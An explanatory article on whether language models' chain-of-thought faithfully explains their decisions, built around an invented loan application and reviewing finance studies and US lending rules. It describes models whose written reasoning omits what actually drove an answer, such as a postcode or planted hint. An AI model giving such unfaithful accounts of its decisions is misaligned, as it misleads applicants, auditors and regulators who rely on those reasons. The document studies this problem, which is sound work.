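# Chain-of-thought as an explanation of language model predictions: faithfulness and use in finance

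## What step-by-step prompting does, and what makes an explanation faithful

In chain-of-thought prompting, a large language model writes out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before it gives an answer. This often makes answers to hard questions more accurate. Developers now train many models, known as reasoning models, to write a long chain of thought before answering, even if the user doesn't ask for one.

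The text also looks like an explanation. A bank that uses a model to sort loan applications gets a paragraph with each decision that reads like the reasons for it. Lenders and regulators want reasons, but experiments have shown that a model's answer can depend on a detail that does not appear in its chain of thought. Many researchers still treat the text as an account of how the model reached its answer. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted 217 papers that do so among 1,000 on the technique from 2024 and 2025.

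Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022, in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They placed eight worked examples, with the steps written out, before a new question, and large models answered in the same format. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest models they tried. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced the examples with one sentence, "Let's think step by step," which raised an OpenAI model's score on the same problems from 10.4 to 40.7 percent. Wei and colleagues called the chain of thought "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model," but said that fully characterizing the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

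### One loan application, answered two ways

In an invented example, an applicant for a personal loan lists an annual income of $48,000, a debt ratio of 41 percent (the share of income that goes to existing debts), two missed payments in the past year, and a home postcode, 00417. A lender gives these four facts to a language model and asks for a one-word answer, "Approve" or "Decline." The model answers "Decline."

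The lender then sends the same application with an instruction to reason step by step before deciding. This time the model returns:

> The income of $48,000 is modest. Existing debts take 41 percent of it, which leaves little room for another monthly payment. The applicant also missed two payments in the past year, so the risk of default is high. Decline.

The decision is the same. The postcode does not appear in the reasoning.

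A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next in a text. Software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. Here *x* is the application together with the instruction, and *a* is the decision. In the one-word version, the software draws *a* from p(*a* | *x*), the model's probability for each decision given the application and instruction. The model has to do any weighing of income against debt within the computation that produces that word.

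In the step-by-step version, the model first draws a chain of thought *c* from p(*c* | *x*), generating each token conditional on the application and the preceding tokens. It then draws the decision from p(*a* | *x*, *c*). When it generates the word "Decline," its input contains the sentence about missed payments as well as the raw entry in the application. The two steps are explicit in the procedure of Kojima and colleagues, which runs the model first to produce the reasoning and then on the question, the reasoning and a closing phrase that asks for the answer.

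Dohan, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Cascades*, wrote the two draws as a single formula. In the loan notation it is

p(*a*, *c* | *x*) = p(*a* | *x*, *c*) · p(*c* | *x*),

and the overall chance of a decision is the sum of this product over every chain the model might write. Suppose that seven times in ten the model writes a chain that dwells on the missed payments, after which it declines with probability 0.95, and three times in ten a chain that dwells on the income, after which it declines with probability 0.30. The overall chance of a refusal is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.30, or about 0.76. The one-word request may well give a different figure, since it is a different instruction and leaves no room for the steps.

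Nobody can sum over all possible texts, so a lender would normally run one chain and take the decision that follows it. The same applicant could get a different chain and a different outcome on another run. Self-consistency samples many chains and keeps the most common answer. This makes the decision more stable, but the decision then comes from a vote, so no single chain explains it.

Current models don't reliably give only an answer when asked for one. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, told 29 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) to give only the final answer and never show working. A third of the time the models still answered at length, often with reasoning. To prevent this, the researchers wrote the opening of the answer themselves and stopped the model within 16 tokens. On competition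 math problems, chain of thought improved the score of Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, by 2.7 points over the answers it gave when only instructed to skip the working, and by 16.0 points over the answers cut short. A lender who wants to know what the written steps add to a loan decision would have to force short answers in the same way.

### Two routes from the application to the decision

In p(*a* | *x*, *c*), the decision depends on both the application and the reasoning. The model's attention mechanism lets each new token draw on all the earlier ones, so the four facts remain available while the model produces its decision. A fact can therefore influence the decision through the written steps, or directly, leaving no trace in the steps. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, draw these as a path from prompt to reasoning to answer and a shortcut from prompt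 to answer, and both can operate at once.

An experimenter can separate them by pairing one version of an application with the reasoning the model wrote for another. Suppose the model declines with probability 0.90 after writing the paragraph above. The experimenter makes a counterfactual input, a copy of the application with one detail changed, here the postcode. The probability falls from 0.90 to 0.80 with the new postcode and the old reasoning, and from 0.90 to 0.65 with the old postcode and the reasoning the model wrote for the new one. Changing the postcode therefore lowers the probability by 10 percentage points directly and by 25 points through the reasoning. This can happen even if neither chain of thought mentions the postcode, because the model may just have described the missed payments more mildly for the applicant from the other neighborhood.

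This calculation is called causal mediation analysis. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applied it to hints planted in questions and found that some hints affected the answer partly through reasoning that never mentioned them. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) points out that splicing is possible because a restarted model cannot distinguish its own reasoning from an edited version.

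### Before the answer, after it, and in summary

A self-explanation is any account a model gives of its own answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and can influence it. If the lender instead gets the one-word refusal and then asks why, the model bases its explanation on the application and the finished decision. That explanation might name the right factors, but it had no part in producing the decision. When Wei and colleagues placed the steps after the answer in their examples, accuracy was about the same as with no steps.

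If the lender uses a commercial reasoning model, it may never see the chain of thought. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw text. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, and Anthropic says this summary preserves the key ideas, but many models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI also withholds the raw reasoning from developers, although they pay for it and it takes up space in the model's context. Developers cannot turn reasoning off in some of both companies' flagship models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

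A summary can add its own errors to those in the chain of thought. The chain might misreport what drove the loan decision, and the summary might then omit the chain's remark about the postcode. Similar omissions occur between the reasoning and the final answer in open-weight models, where outsiders can read both. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined 10,506 cases in which such models followed a misleading hint. In 55.4 percent of them, words relating to the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer. Researchers who report findings about "the model's explanation" therefore need to specify which text they mean.

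### Faithful and plausible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what drove the model's answer, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers kept confusing the two and that this was dangerous. The loan paragraph is plausible because it cites debts and missed payments, which a loan officer expects. If the postcode changed the decision, the paragraph is not faithful. The explanation "Declined because of postcode 00417" could then be faithful, though few loan officers would find it convincing.

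Jacovi and Goldberg thought an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful might be the worst case. Their example was a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation is the model's actual reasoning. The judge cannot catch the error by reading more closely, because someone who could tell whether the explanation matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. So when a loan officer rates a chain of thought as sensible, the rating measures its plausibility, not its faithfulness.

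An explanation can also help people without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would do better at their task, even though the highlights don't reflect how the model works.

Since nobody can lay an explanation beside the model's true reasoning, tests of faithfulness rest on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg found three in the literature, without endorsing them:

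- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs exactly when its reasoning is similar. Two near-identical applicants with the same outcome should then get similar explanations.
- Two models make the same predictions exactly when they reason the same way. An explanation that would lead to a different decision from the model's own is then unfaithful.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Feature attribution, which gives each input detail a number for how much it moved the output, leans on this one.

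Loans strain the last assumption, because a 41 percent debt ratio may count for little until it comes with missed payments.

They also expected every explanation method to fail somewhere. An explanation only approximates the model and loses information, so it will misrepresent the model on some inputs. They therefore proposed asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs. A lender might find, for example, that a model's stated reasons are reliable for salaried applicants but not for self-employed ones.

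### Complete, sound and causally dependent

To correctly report what drove the answer, an explanation must meet several requirements, and it can meet some but not others. The loan example can show each failure separately if we assume we know which facts influenced the decision, though no real lender knows this.

An explanation is complete if it includes every factor that affected the decision. Suppose the debt ratio, the missed payments and the postcode all did, and the model writes the paragraph above without the remark about income. The two factors it cites, the debt ratio and the missed payments, did affect the decision, and rewriting the sentence about missed payments would turn the refusal into an approval. The explanation's only fault is that it is incomplete, because it omits the postcode.

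An explanation is sound if it cites only factors that influenced the answer. Suppose a model rejects an applicant solely because of their debt ratio and missed payments, but its explanation also mentions a modest income. The explanation is complete, and the decision still depends on the text about missed payments. But the explanation is unsound because income had no influence. With the debt ratio held at 41 percent, the model would have rejected the applicant even with an income of $90,000.

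Causal dependence means that changing the stated reasoning would change the answer. Suppose again that the debt ratio and the missed payments are the only influences on the model's decision, and that the chain of thought cites exactly those two. An experimenter replaces the reasoning with a paragraph that recommends approval, and the model still declines because it had already decided from the application itself. The original reasoning listed the right factors but had no effect on the answer. Explanations written after a decision always lack causal dependence, since they can't affect a decision that has already been made.

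No transcript can reveal that last failure. For this reason, *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) separates two notions of faithfulness. The first is whether the model's steps match the correct steps. A model can meet this standard even if it wrote the steps as an after-the-fact justification. The second, stricter notion is whether the next step follows from the replacement when an intermediate step is given a different value.

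Jia and colleagues define reasoning as complete if the conditional mutual information I(*x*; *a* | *c*) is close to zero, where *x* is the application, *a* the decision and *c* the reasoning. This means that once an observer has the reasoning, the application adds almost nothing to a prediction of the decision. Suppose applicants from two equally common postcodes receive identical reasoning, but the model declines 90 percent of one group and 50 percent of the other. Knowing the postcode then removes about 0.15 of the observer's 0.88 bits of uncertainty, so the reasoning is incomplete. However, the measure can miss an influence that matters to a lender. If the postcode affects the decision only by making the reasoning harsher, the score is perfect because the text carries all of the postcode's effect, even though it never mentions the postcode.

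### The four criteria of Barez and colleagues

Barez and colleagues define a faithful explanation as a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, meaning a simplified description that gets the causally important parts right. They break this into four criteria. Each reasoning step must be causally relevant, so replacing a step with its negation should change the answer. The conclusion must causally depend on the reasoning. The reasoning must be complete, disclosing all the critical causes. It should also be sound, that is, correct by the standards of the field, such as logic or the law.

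Their vocabulary overlaps awkwardly with that of other researchers.

| Property | Barez and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No factor that mattered is missing | completeness | completeness |
| Changing the reasoning changes the answer | causal dependence | necessity |
| Each individual step affects the answer | causal relevance | no term |
| The reasoning is correct by the field's standards | soundness | no term |
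| The reasoning alone is enough to predict the answer | no term | sufficiency |

The word "sound" needs the most care. In the sense defined earlier, it means that every cited factor influenced the answer. The closest criterion in the table is causal relevance, but the two differ. The debt ratio in the application might well have influenced the decision, even if reversing the sentence about it in the chain of thought would have no effect. Soundness in the sense of Barez and colleagues can also conflict with accurate reporting. A chain of thought that openly counts the postcode against the applicant may describe the decision perfectly and still be unsound if the law forbids using postcodes that way. They concede that soundness is "not a strict requirement" because a model can itself reason badly, but in the next paragraph they call the four criteria jointly necessary. The concession seems the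 better position, because an auditor most needs an accurate report of bad reasoning.

They then sort known failures by the criteria each one breaks. Relevance, dependence and completeness all fail when a cue in the question drives the answer and the model writes a justification that ignores it. They call such text actively misleading. Relevance, completeness and soundness fail, but not necessarily dependence, when a model makes an error in its steps and continues as if it had not. The loan paragraph would do this if it put the debt ratio at 14 percent and then treated it as 41. A hidden shortcut, such as a memorized pattern working alongside the written steps, may break only completeness, and they describe the chain of thought in that case as "lossy, not false."

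Researchers disagree about how much an omission matters. Zaman and Srivastava, replying to a 2025 version of the paper, argued that any short text must compress a computation spread across the whole network, so an explanation that omits a factor may be incomplete but otherwise true. Barez and colleagues now accept that a chain of thought can leave things out and still be informative, but they consider it unfaithful if it omits a critical cause. The distinction is useful to an engineer debugging the loan model, because an incomplete explanation can still show that the missed payments counted. It is much less useful to the applicant in 00417, who would be left disputing the missed payments when the postcode had decided the case.

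## Step-by-step prompting in financial classification: accuracy and readability

A loan officer can check much of a chain of thought without access to the model. The facts in the paragraph about the applicant in 00417 all match the application. If the paragraph had added that debts take $1,640 a month, the officer could confirm the arithmetic, since 41 percent of $48,000 is $19,680 a year. The officer can also see that the steps support the verdict, because heavy debts and missed payments count against an applicant.

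A mistake in any of these would justify rechecking the file. But the paragraph passes every check whether or not the postcode decided the case, because nothing in the text shows which facts the model used. Most finance studies of step-by-step prompting measure whether the steps make answers more accurate, and some also judge how readable the steps are, but they don't test which facts the model used.

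### Exam questions and earnings forecasts

Written steps often help when a financial question takes several operations to answer. In *FinCoT*, Nitarach, Sirichotedumrong and colleagues (2025) tested four prompts on 1,032 multiple-choice questions in the style of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams. The first gave only the question, the second added a request to reason step by step, and the third used tags to separate the reasoning from the answer. The fourth, FinCoT, kept the tags and added expert templates, which are text flowcharts of how an analyst would work through a topic such as bonds or derivatives. The team drafted the flowcharts with an AI research tool, and people with financial training reviewed them.

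The templates raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B-Base, a small general-purpose model, from 63.2 to 80.5 percent. The accuracy of Fin-R1, a model trained for finance, rose from 65.7 to 75.8 percent. The results for six of the nine models, in percent correct, show how much of these gains came from the templates.

| Model | Question only | Plain step-by-step | Tagged steps | Expert templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
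| Qwen3-8B-Base | 63.2 | 72.6 | 78.5 | 80.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B-IT | 52.8 | 77.8 | 76.7 | 75.6 |
| Fin-R1 | 65.7 | 75.2 | 74.3 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode | 88.2 | 89.1 | 88.2 | 87.2 |
| DianJin-R1-7B | 78.4 | 67.7 | 68.8 | 79.8 |
| Fin-o1-8B | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.4 | 77.2 |

The plain request accounted for 9.5 of the 10.1 points that Fin-R1 gained. Tagged steps accounted for 15.3 of the 17.3 points that Qwen3-8B-Base gained, and the expert content added only 2. The templates were the best of the four prompts for only three of the nine models. Except for Fin-R1, models already trained to reason gained little accuracy or lost some. Nitarach and colleagues suspect that the template interferes with the way of reasoning these models have learned.

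Models could also write their own steps when given the question-only prompt, so the first column doesn't measure performance without reasoning. Measuring that would require forcing models to give short answers, as in the tests by Ariel and colleagues.

Nitarach and colleagues also report that the templates made the reasoning clearer, as scored on a three-point scale, and much shorter. Qwen3-8B-Base wrote about 380 tokens per question with the templates and 3,420 with tags alone. Short reasoning in a familiar order is easier to check. But the order comes from the prompt, so its resemblance to an analyst's work is not evidence of how the model reached its answer. If a lender wrote a template covering income, debts and payment history, every explanation would cover those topics but probably never mention the postcode, because the template has no step for it.

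In *Financial Statement Analysis with Large Language Models* (2024), Kim, Muhn and Nikolaev gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo the balance sheets and income statements of real companies, with names and years removed, and asked whether each company's earnings would rise or fall the following year. The model was right 52 percent of the time with a simple prompt and 60 percent with a prompt that told it to identify trends, compute financial ratios and then make a forecast. Human analysts were right 53 percent of the time in the month after the statements came out, and a neural network trained specifically for this task was right about 60 percent of the time.

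To test whether the model's written analysis contained useful information, the researchers then trained a second network to predict earnings from that text alone. It was right 59 percent of the time, and they concluded that the text offers insight into a company's prospects. It may, but a text that argues for growth also reveals the model's forecast, and a network that had only learned to recover that forecast would be right about 60 percent of the time too. In either case, the result shows that the text carries information about the company, but not whether the ratios in the text led the model to its forecast.

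The accuracy gain may not carry over to other settings. *The Promise and Peril of Generative AI* (2024) describes an attempt to reproduce the advantage over analysts, in which a GPT model predicted the direction of earnings correctly 47.7 percent of the time and analysts 71.1 percent. This is not a clean refutation, because the tests were very different, as shown by the analysts' score of only 53 percent in the original. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to the sample, the period, the wording of the task and possibly the model having memorized outcomes from its training data. Kim and colleagues had tried to rule out memorization by testing 2023 earnings, which fell outside the model's training period, and found similar accuracy.

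### Financial sentiment

Sentiment classification labels financial news as positive, negative or neutral. The evidence that step-by-step reasoning improves accuracy on this task is less favorable than *Analogy-Driven Financial Chain-of-Thought (AD-FCoT)* (2025) suggests. The paper, which proposes a prompting method for the task, says that such reasoning "often leads to more accurate and transparent predictions."

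Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, tested three OpenAI models on 4,845 sentences from financial news. Between five and eight people with a knowledge of finance had labeled each sentence. The two researchers, who work at the asset manager BlackRock, compared four prompts. One asked for the label alone, one for the label and then an explanation, and two for short or long reasoning before the label. They scored each prompt by macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the three labels equal weight however common they are. On the sentences where all the human labelers agreed, the scores were:

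| Model | Label only | Label, then explanation | Short reasoning, then label | Long reasoning, then label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.895 | 0.865 | 0.841 | 0.866 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.890 | 0.830 | 0.776 | 0.799 |
| o3-mini | 0.797 | 0.825 | 0.776 | 0.784 |

GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored lower when they reasoned before giving a label, both here and on sentences where the labelers disagreed. The third model, o3-mini, is a reasoning model and wrote hidden reasoning under every prompt, including the one that asked only for a label.

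The written steps can explain only part of the drop in score. GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.114 with short reasoning, but it also fell by 0.060 when the prompt asked for an explanation after the label, too late to affect it. So changing the instructions alone can cause about half of the drop.

Vamvourellis and Mehta also found that scores fell as the models' output got longer, and took this as a sign of overthinking. Another possible explanation is that models write more about difficult sentences and get those wrong more often anyway. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would have to vary the length of the reasoning on the same sentence.

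A lower score doesn't always mean worse judgment, either. Human labelers usually called a 1 percent rise in sales positive. Models that reasoned at length sometimes called it neutral because so small a rise hardly matters. Vamvourellis and Mehta describe that reasoning as economically sound. The benchmark measures agreement with a quick human impression, and nobody checked the labels against later share prices. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), a study of reasoning in sentiment analysis generally, links such drops in score to task complexity.

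These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their exact scores are weak evidence about current models, but the trade-off is still relevant to a lender. GPT-4.1 and o3-mini scored higher when they gave the label before the explanation than with either kind of prior reasoning. A lender that chose its prompt by accuracy could therefore end up with explanations that had no part in the decision.

### Explanations of credit decisions

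In *Exploring the Reliability of Self-Explanation and Its Relationship with Classification*, Yuan, Zhang and Ma (2025) of American Express studied how often such explanations contain errors. They used the German credit data, a public set of loan applicants with known good or bad credit. They tested three models small enough for a company to run on its own machines: Meta's Llama-3.2-3B, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and Google's Gemma-2-2B, which have between 2 and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On a sample with equally many good and bad applicants, Llama classified 68 percent correctly, while Phi and Gemma each got 51 percent, about the same as random guessing.

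The researchers read each model's explanations for 50 good and 50 bad applicants. Depending on the model and the group, 16 to 32 percent of explanations contained at least one statement that didn't match the application. Between 52 and 82 percent had what the researchers call a causality issue.

An explanation has a "causality issue" if it presents an unfavorable fact as support for a favorable verdict, or the reverse. For example, "The applicant missed two payments, which shows experience with credit. Approve" would fail this test. The test compares the explanation with the verdict, so it measures consistency, not faithfulness. If training led a model to favor people who miss payments, an explanation that stated this would be faithful but would still fail.

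The models also gave their verdicts before their explanations. *Natural Language Inference as a Judge* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the same dataset and models, describes responses that state the verdict in the first sentence and the reasons in the rest. The error rates were therefore measured on after-the-fact explanations and may not apply to a chain of thought.

Wu and colleagues counted individual reasons, which makes the errors look much rarer. Of 1,872 reasons, 3.9 percent were factually wrong and 17.6 percent contradicted the verdict. The two sets of figures are compatible, because a whole explanation counts as flawed if it contains one bad reason. Llama gave about nine reasons per applicant and the other two models about five. If each reason had an independent 17.6 percent chance of contradicting the verdict, about 81 percent of Llama's explanations and 62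 percent of the others' would contain a contradiction. The observed averages were 81 percent for Llama, 60 for Phi and 52 for Gemma. Llama's poor result may therefore be due more to longer explanations than to worse logic.

Software can do some of this checking. Wu and colleagues trained small language models on their annotated reasons and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faulty and faultless reasons. Guessing would score 0.5. One of the models, RoBERTa, scored 0.92 at detecting factual errors and 0.96 at detecting contradictions. GPT-4o, without this training, scored 0.76 and 0.51. A lender could screen explanations this way, but would detect only errors visible in the text.

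### Whether a faulty explanation signals a wrong verdict

Yuan, Zhang and Ma reported that models made more mistakes when explaining wrong verdicts than when explaining correct ones. They ran twelve tests, one for each combination of model, applicant group and type of error, and all gave P values below 0.0001. A P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no relationship. If the finding holds, a lender could treat a factual error in an explanation as a warning about the decision itself.

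The published numbers don't support the claim. The following recalculation does not appear in the paper. For each group of 50 applicants there are four possible outcomes, since the explanation either has an error or doesn't, and the verdict is either right or wrong. A test of independence asks whether wrong verdicts are more common among the explanations with errors. The reported figures instead match a test of whether all four outcomes are equally common, with 12.5 applicants in each. If *O* is the number of applicants with a given outcome, that statistic is

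χ² = Σ (*O* − 12.5)² / 12.5 = Σ *O*² / 12.5 − 50.

For Llama's factual errors on the group labeled "positive," the paper reports χ² = 23.28 and P = 0.0000353. This P value is correct for the equal-outcomes test, which has three degrees of freedom. A test of independence on four such counts has one degree of freedom, which would give P = 0.0000014. The other P values also fit three degrees of freedom, apart from small discrepancies.

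The formula can be run backward to find the counts. The squares of the four numbers must add up to 12.5 × 73.28, or 916. Since 16 percent of the explanations had an error, two of the numbers add up to 8 and the other two to 42. Only two sets of whole numbers work:

- 3 and 5 with an error, 21 and 21 without;
- 4 and 4 with an error, 22 and 20 without.

A proper test of independence gives no evidence of a relationship in either set (χ² = 0.42, P = 0.52 for the first; χ² = 0.02, P = 0.90 for the second).

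A later paper from the same team points to the first set. Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Empowering Small Language Models with Factual Hallucination-Aware Reasoning for Financial Classification*, used the same three models and again 50 good and 50 bad applicants. They report a correlation of 0.0447 between Llama's factual errors and its wrong verdicts, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. That value fits the first set and not the second. Their accuracy figures also imply that the "positive" group consists of the applicants with bad credit, which gives these counts:

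| Llama, applicants with bad credit | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation has a factual error | 3 | 5 |
| Explanation has no factual error | 21 | 21 |

The flaw is clearest in the results for Gemma. The scores in the 2026 paper imply that Gemma called 99 of the 100 applicants good, including all 50 who had good credit. Errors in its explanations for those 50 can't be related to wrong verdicts, because there were none. Yet the 2025 paper reports its largest statistic, 96.24, for this group. The equal-outcomes formula gives exactly that number if 8 explanations contain an error, 42 don't, and the two categories for wrong verdicts are empty.

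When the two groups are combined, Gemma's factual errors show some association with its wrong decisions. It made factual errors about 16 of the bad applicants and 8 of the good ones, and it wrongly approved nearly all the bad ones. The correlation is 0.199, with a P value just under 0.05, which is weak evidence from 100 cases. The correlations for Llama and Phi are close to zero. The American Express team has published its annotations, so anyone can run the correct test on the full data.

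Yuan, Wu and colleagues also tried to make the verdicts more accurate by telling each model which of its statements human annotators had marked as factually wrong, then asking it to improve its decision and reasoning. By their scores, Llama went from 71 to 77 correct verdicts out of 100 and Gemma from 51 to 54, while Phi stayed at 51. Correcting the facts may have improved the decisions, but a model told that its response was faulty may also simply switch its verdict. The researchers had no comparison in which they flagged true statements as wrong. Gemma did slightly better with feedback from an imperfect automatic checker than with the human annotations.

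### How often researchers treat the text as an explanation

*Interpretable LLMs for Credit Risk* (Golec and AlabdulJalil, 2025) reviews 60 papers and lists chain-of-thought prompts, alongside feature attribution, among the methods for making credit models interpretable. Audits of loan decisions have since compared the two directly. Golec and AlabdulJalil also note that causal and counterfactual reasoning is "almost absent" from language models in finance, which makes it hard to know how a model really decides.

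Barez and colleagues surveyed papers from every field. They collected the 1,000 most recent, as of June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and mentioned chain of thought in the abstract. They used GPT-4o to sort the papers, based on extracts, into five levels, from no claim about interpretability to a claim that a system's safety rests on its visible reasoning. They counted 21.7 percent of the papers as relying on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's computation. In 18.6 percent the method depended on this, and in 3.1 percent a safety or deployment argument did. Another 15.2 percent presented the reasoning to readers as an explanation but built nothing on it.

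The extracts came to at most 12,000 characters per paper, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some of them. The researchers added manual checks for three high-stakes fields, where 14 of 35 medical papers, 14 of 37 papers on autonomous systems and 3 of 13 papers on law and finance (23 percent) relied on the chain of thought. Barez and colleagues describe all three shares as higher than average, but with only 13 papers in law and finance, one more or one fewer relying on it would move that share by almost 8 points.

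## Why finance asks for reasons, and what kind of reasons the law requires

Whether a lender can use a chain of thought as its explanation depends on who will read it and what they will do with it.

Congress had applicants in mind as the readers of lenders' reasons when it amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US law against discrimination in lending, in 1976. The legislative history, as quoted in Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, gives examples of reasons that would help applicants, including short residence in the area, a recent change of job, and overextended finances. An applicant who learns that missed payments counted against them can check the credit file and dispute an error. If the file is correct, the applicant can pay down debts and try again.

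Both responses depend on a faithful explanation. Suppose the applicant in 00417 believes the model's paragraph and cuts debt payments by $5,280 a year to bring the debt ratio down from 41 to 30 percent. If the postcode drove the refusal, the next application may well fail too. An applicant who wants to improve their chances also needs reasons they can understand and act on. The postcode would be a faithful reason, but it would be hard to act on because the applicant would have to move house.

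An investigator looking for discrimination most needs a complete explanation, because an omitted factor may be a postcode that stands in for race. It doesn't have to be simple, because the investigator can use statistics and compare thousands of applicants.

Specialists at a bank also validate models, which means checking whether they work and where they will fail. They need explanations that are faithful across many applications, including unusual ones. A model might decline people from 00417 because a factory there closed during the years its training data covers, and it would then make mistakes once the area recovered. A validator who read explanations that mentioned only debt would have no reason to look for this. Validators can work with technical or incomplete explanations if they know what is missing.

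A government bank examiner can't review every loan, so they need records of how the bank tested the model and its explanations, and of who is responsible for the results. A well-written explanation is of little use to the examiner if the bank hasn't tested it.

Analysts and investors don't always need a model's stated reasoning to be faithful. When a model discusses trends and ratios before it forecasts earnings, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, an analyst can check those claims against the accounts and judge the argument, even if it isn't what led the model to its forecast. But an analyst who uses the text to decide how far to trust the forecast needs it to be faithful. If the model recognized the company and recalled its later results, a sensible discussion of ratios would give the analyst false confidence in the model's forecasts of future earnings.

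### Adverse action notices

A US lender that turns down an applicant must send an adverse action notice, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to request them. Regulation B (12 CFR 1002.9) sets out this rule, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an official interpretation of it.

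The CFPB's interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored." The lender must disclose the principal reasons, with no fixed number, though the CFPB considers more than four unlikely to help. A lender that uses a credit scoring system must disclose every factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant wouldn't see how it relates to creditworthiness. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence."

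The rule therefore requires a notice to be faithful and to be complete about the principal reasons, but it doesn't require much that an applicant can act on. If the postcode alone drove the refusal in the loan example, a notice based on the model's paragraph would break the rule, because the debt ratio was not a reason. If the postcode, the debts and the missed payments all played a large part, the notice would still break the rule by omitting the postcode. A notice that gave "home postcode" as a principal reason would be accurate, but it could also be evidence against the lender, since using a postcode as a stand-in for race is discrimination under the same Act.

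Regulation B comes with sample forms on which a lender can tick reasons from a list. Under the official commentary on the forms, as republished on CustomsMobile, ticking the closest reason is not enough if the lender actually used a different factor. For example, a lender that refused an applicant because of their postcode could not just tick a box about excessive debts. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires lenders to disclose the factors behind a credit bureau's score, but the CFPB's interpretation states explicitly that this disclosure doesn't satisfy the duty to give specific reasons.

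The interpretation also describes acceptable ways to choose the reasons, and the ones it describes are arithmetic. In one method, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, and cites the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose a lender used a traditional scorecard for the applicant in 00417, with a pass mark of 110 points:

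| Factor | Applicant's points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 30 | 32 | 2 |
| Debt ratio | 18 | 27 | 9 |
| Missed payments | 10 | 28 | 18 |
| Postcode | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Total | 63 | 112 | 49 |

The lender would cite the postcode, the missed payments and the debt ratio, and could leave out income. These reasons come from the same numbers that produced the refusal, so they can't differ from the actual basis for the decision as a written account can.

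A language model has no scorecard points to compare. A lender could get something similar by replacing each fact about an applicant in turn with a typical value for applicants who barely passed, then measuring how much the chance of refusal fell. The CFPB accepts any method that gives results "substantially similar" to those of the methods it describes, but those methods assume a scorecard, and it is unclear whether this substitute would qualify. Asking the model for its reasons is further from the standard, because no measurement connects the answer to the decision. *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026), from FinRegLab, a research organization that studies technology in lending, recommends that lenders validate an explanation technique in the setting where they will use it.

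Keeping a loan officer in the process changes which reasons the lender must give. When a person decides by judgment, the notice must give factors that this person actually reviewed. When a lender combines scoring with judgment, the reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed, or from both stages if scoring leaves the case undecided and an officer then refuses it. By analogy, a lender that treats the language model's refusal as final must report the model's reasons. These rules are harder to apply when an officer reads the model's paragraph and signs. The lender could argue that the reasons were debts and missed payments, because the officer reviewed nothing else. That argument seems weak if the officer nearly always agrees with the model, because then the model is making the decision.

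The CFPB used to apply these rules to algorithms explicitly. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) concluded that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for a refusal even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the sample checklist when its reasons were inaccurate. The CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other documents, on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*).

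The circulars explained how the agency read Regulation B, and the requirements they relied on are still in the official interpretation, so withdrawing them did not exempt complex models. A lender that can't work out why its model declined someone still can't send that person a compliant statement of reasons.

### Model risk guidance and bank examiners

Bank supervisors have their own rules about models, which now cover language models less than older models. From 2011 the main US document was SR 11-7, in which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) advised banks on the danger of relying on a wrong or misused model. On April 17, 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

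SR 26-2 describes several ways to validate a model. Evaluating the theory behind it may be important for some models, but the agencies think interpretability measures or comparisons with other models may be more practical for others. Banks should also compare a model's outputs with what happened later, which the agencies call outcomes analysis. The agencies also expect "effective challenge", meaning criticism from independent experts with enough standing to get the model changed. The same principles apply when a bank buys a model from a vendor that keeps its code secret.

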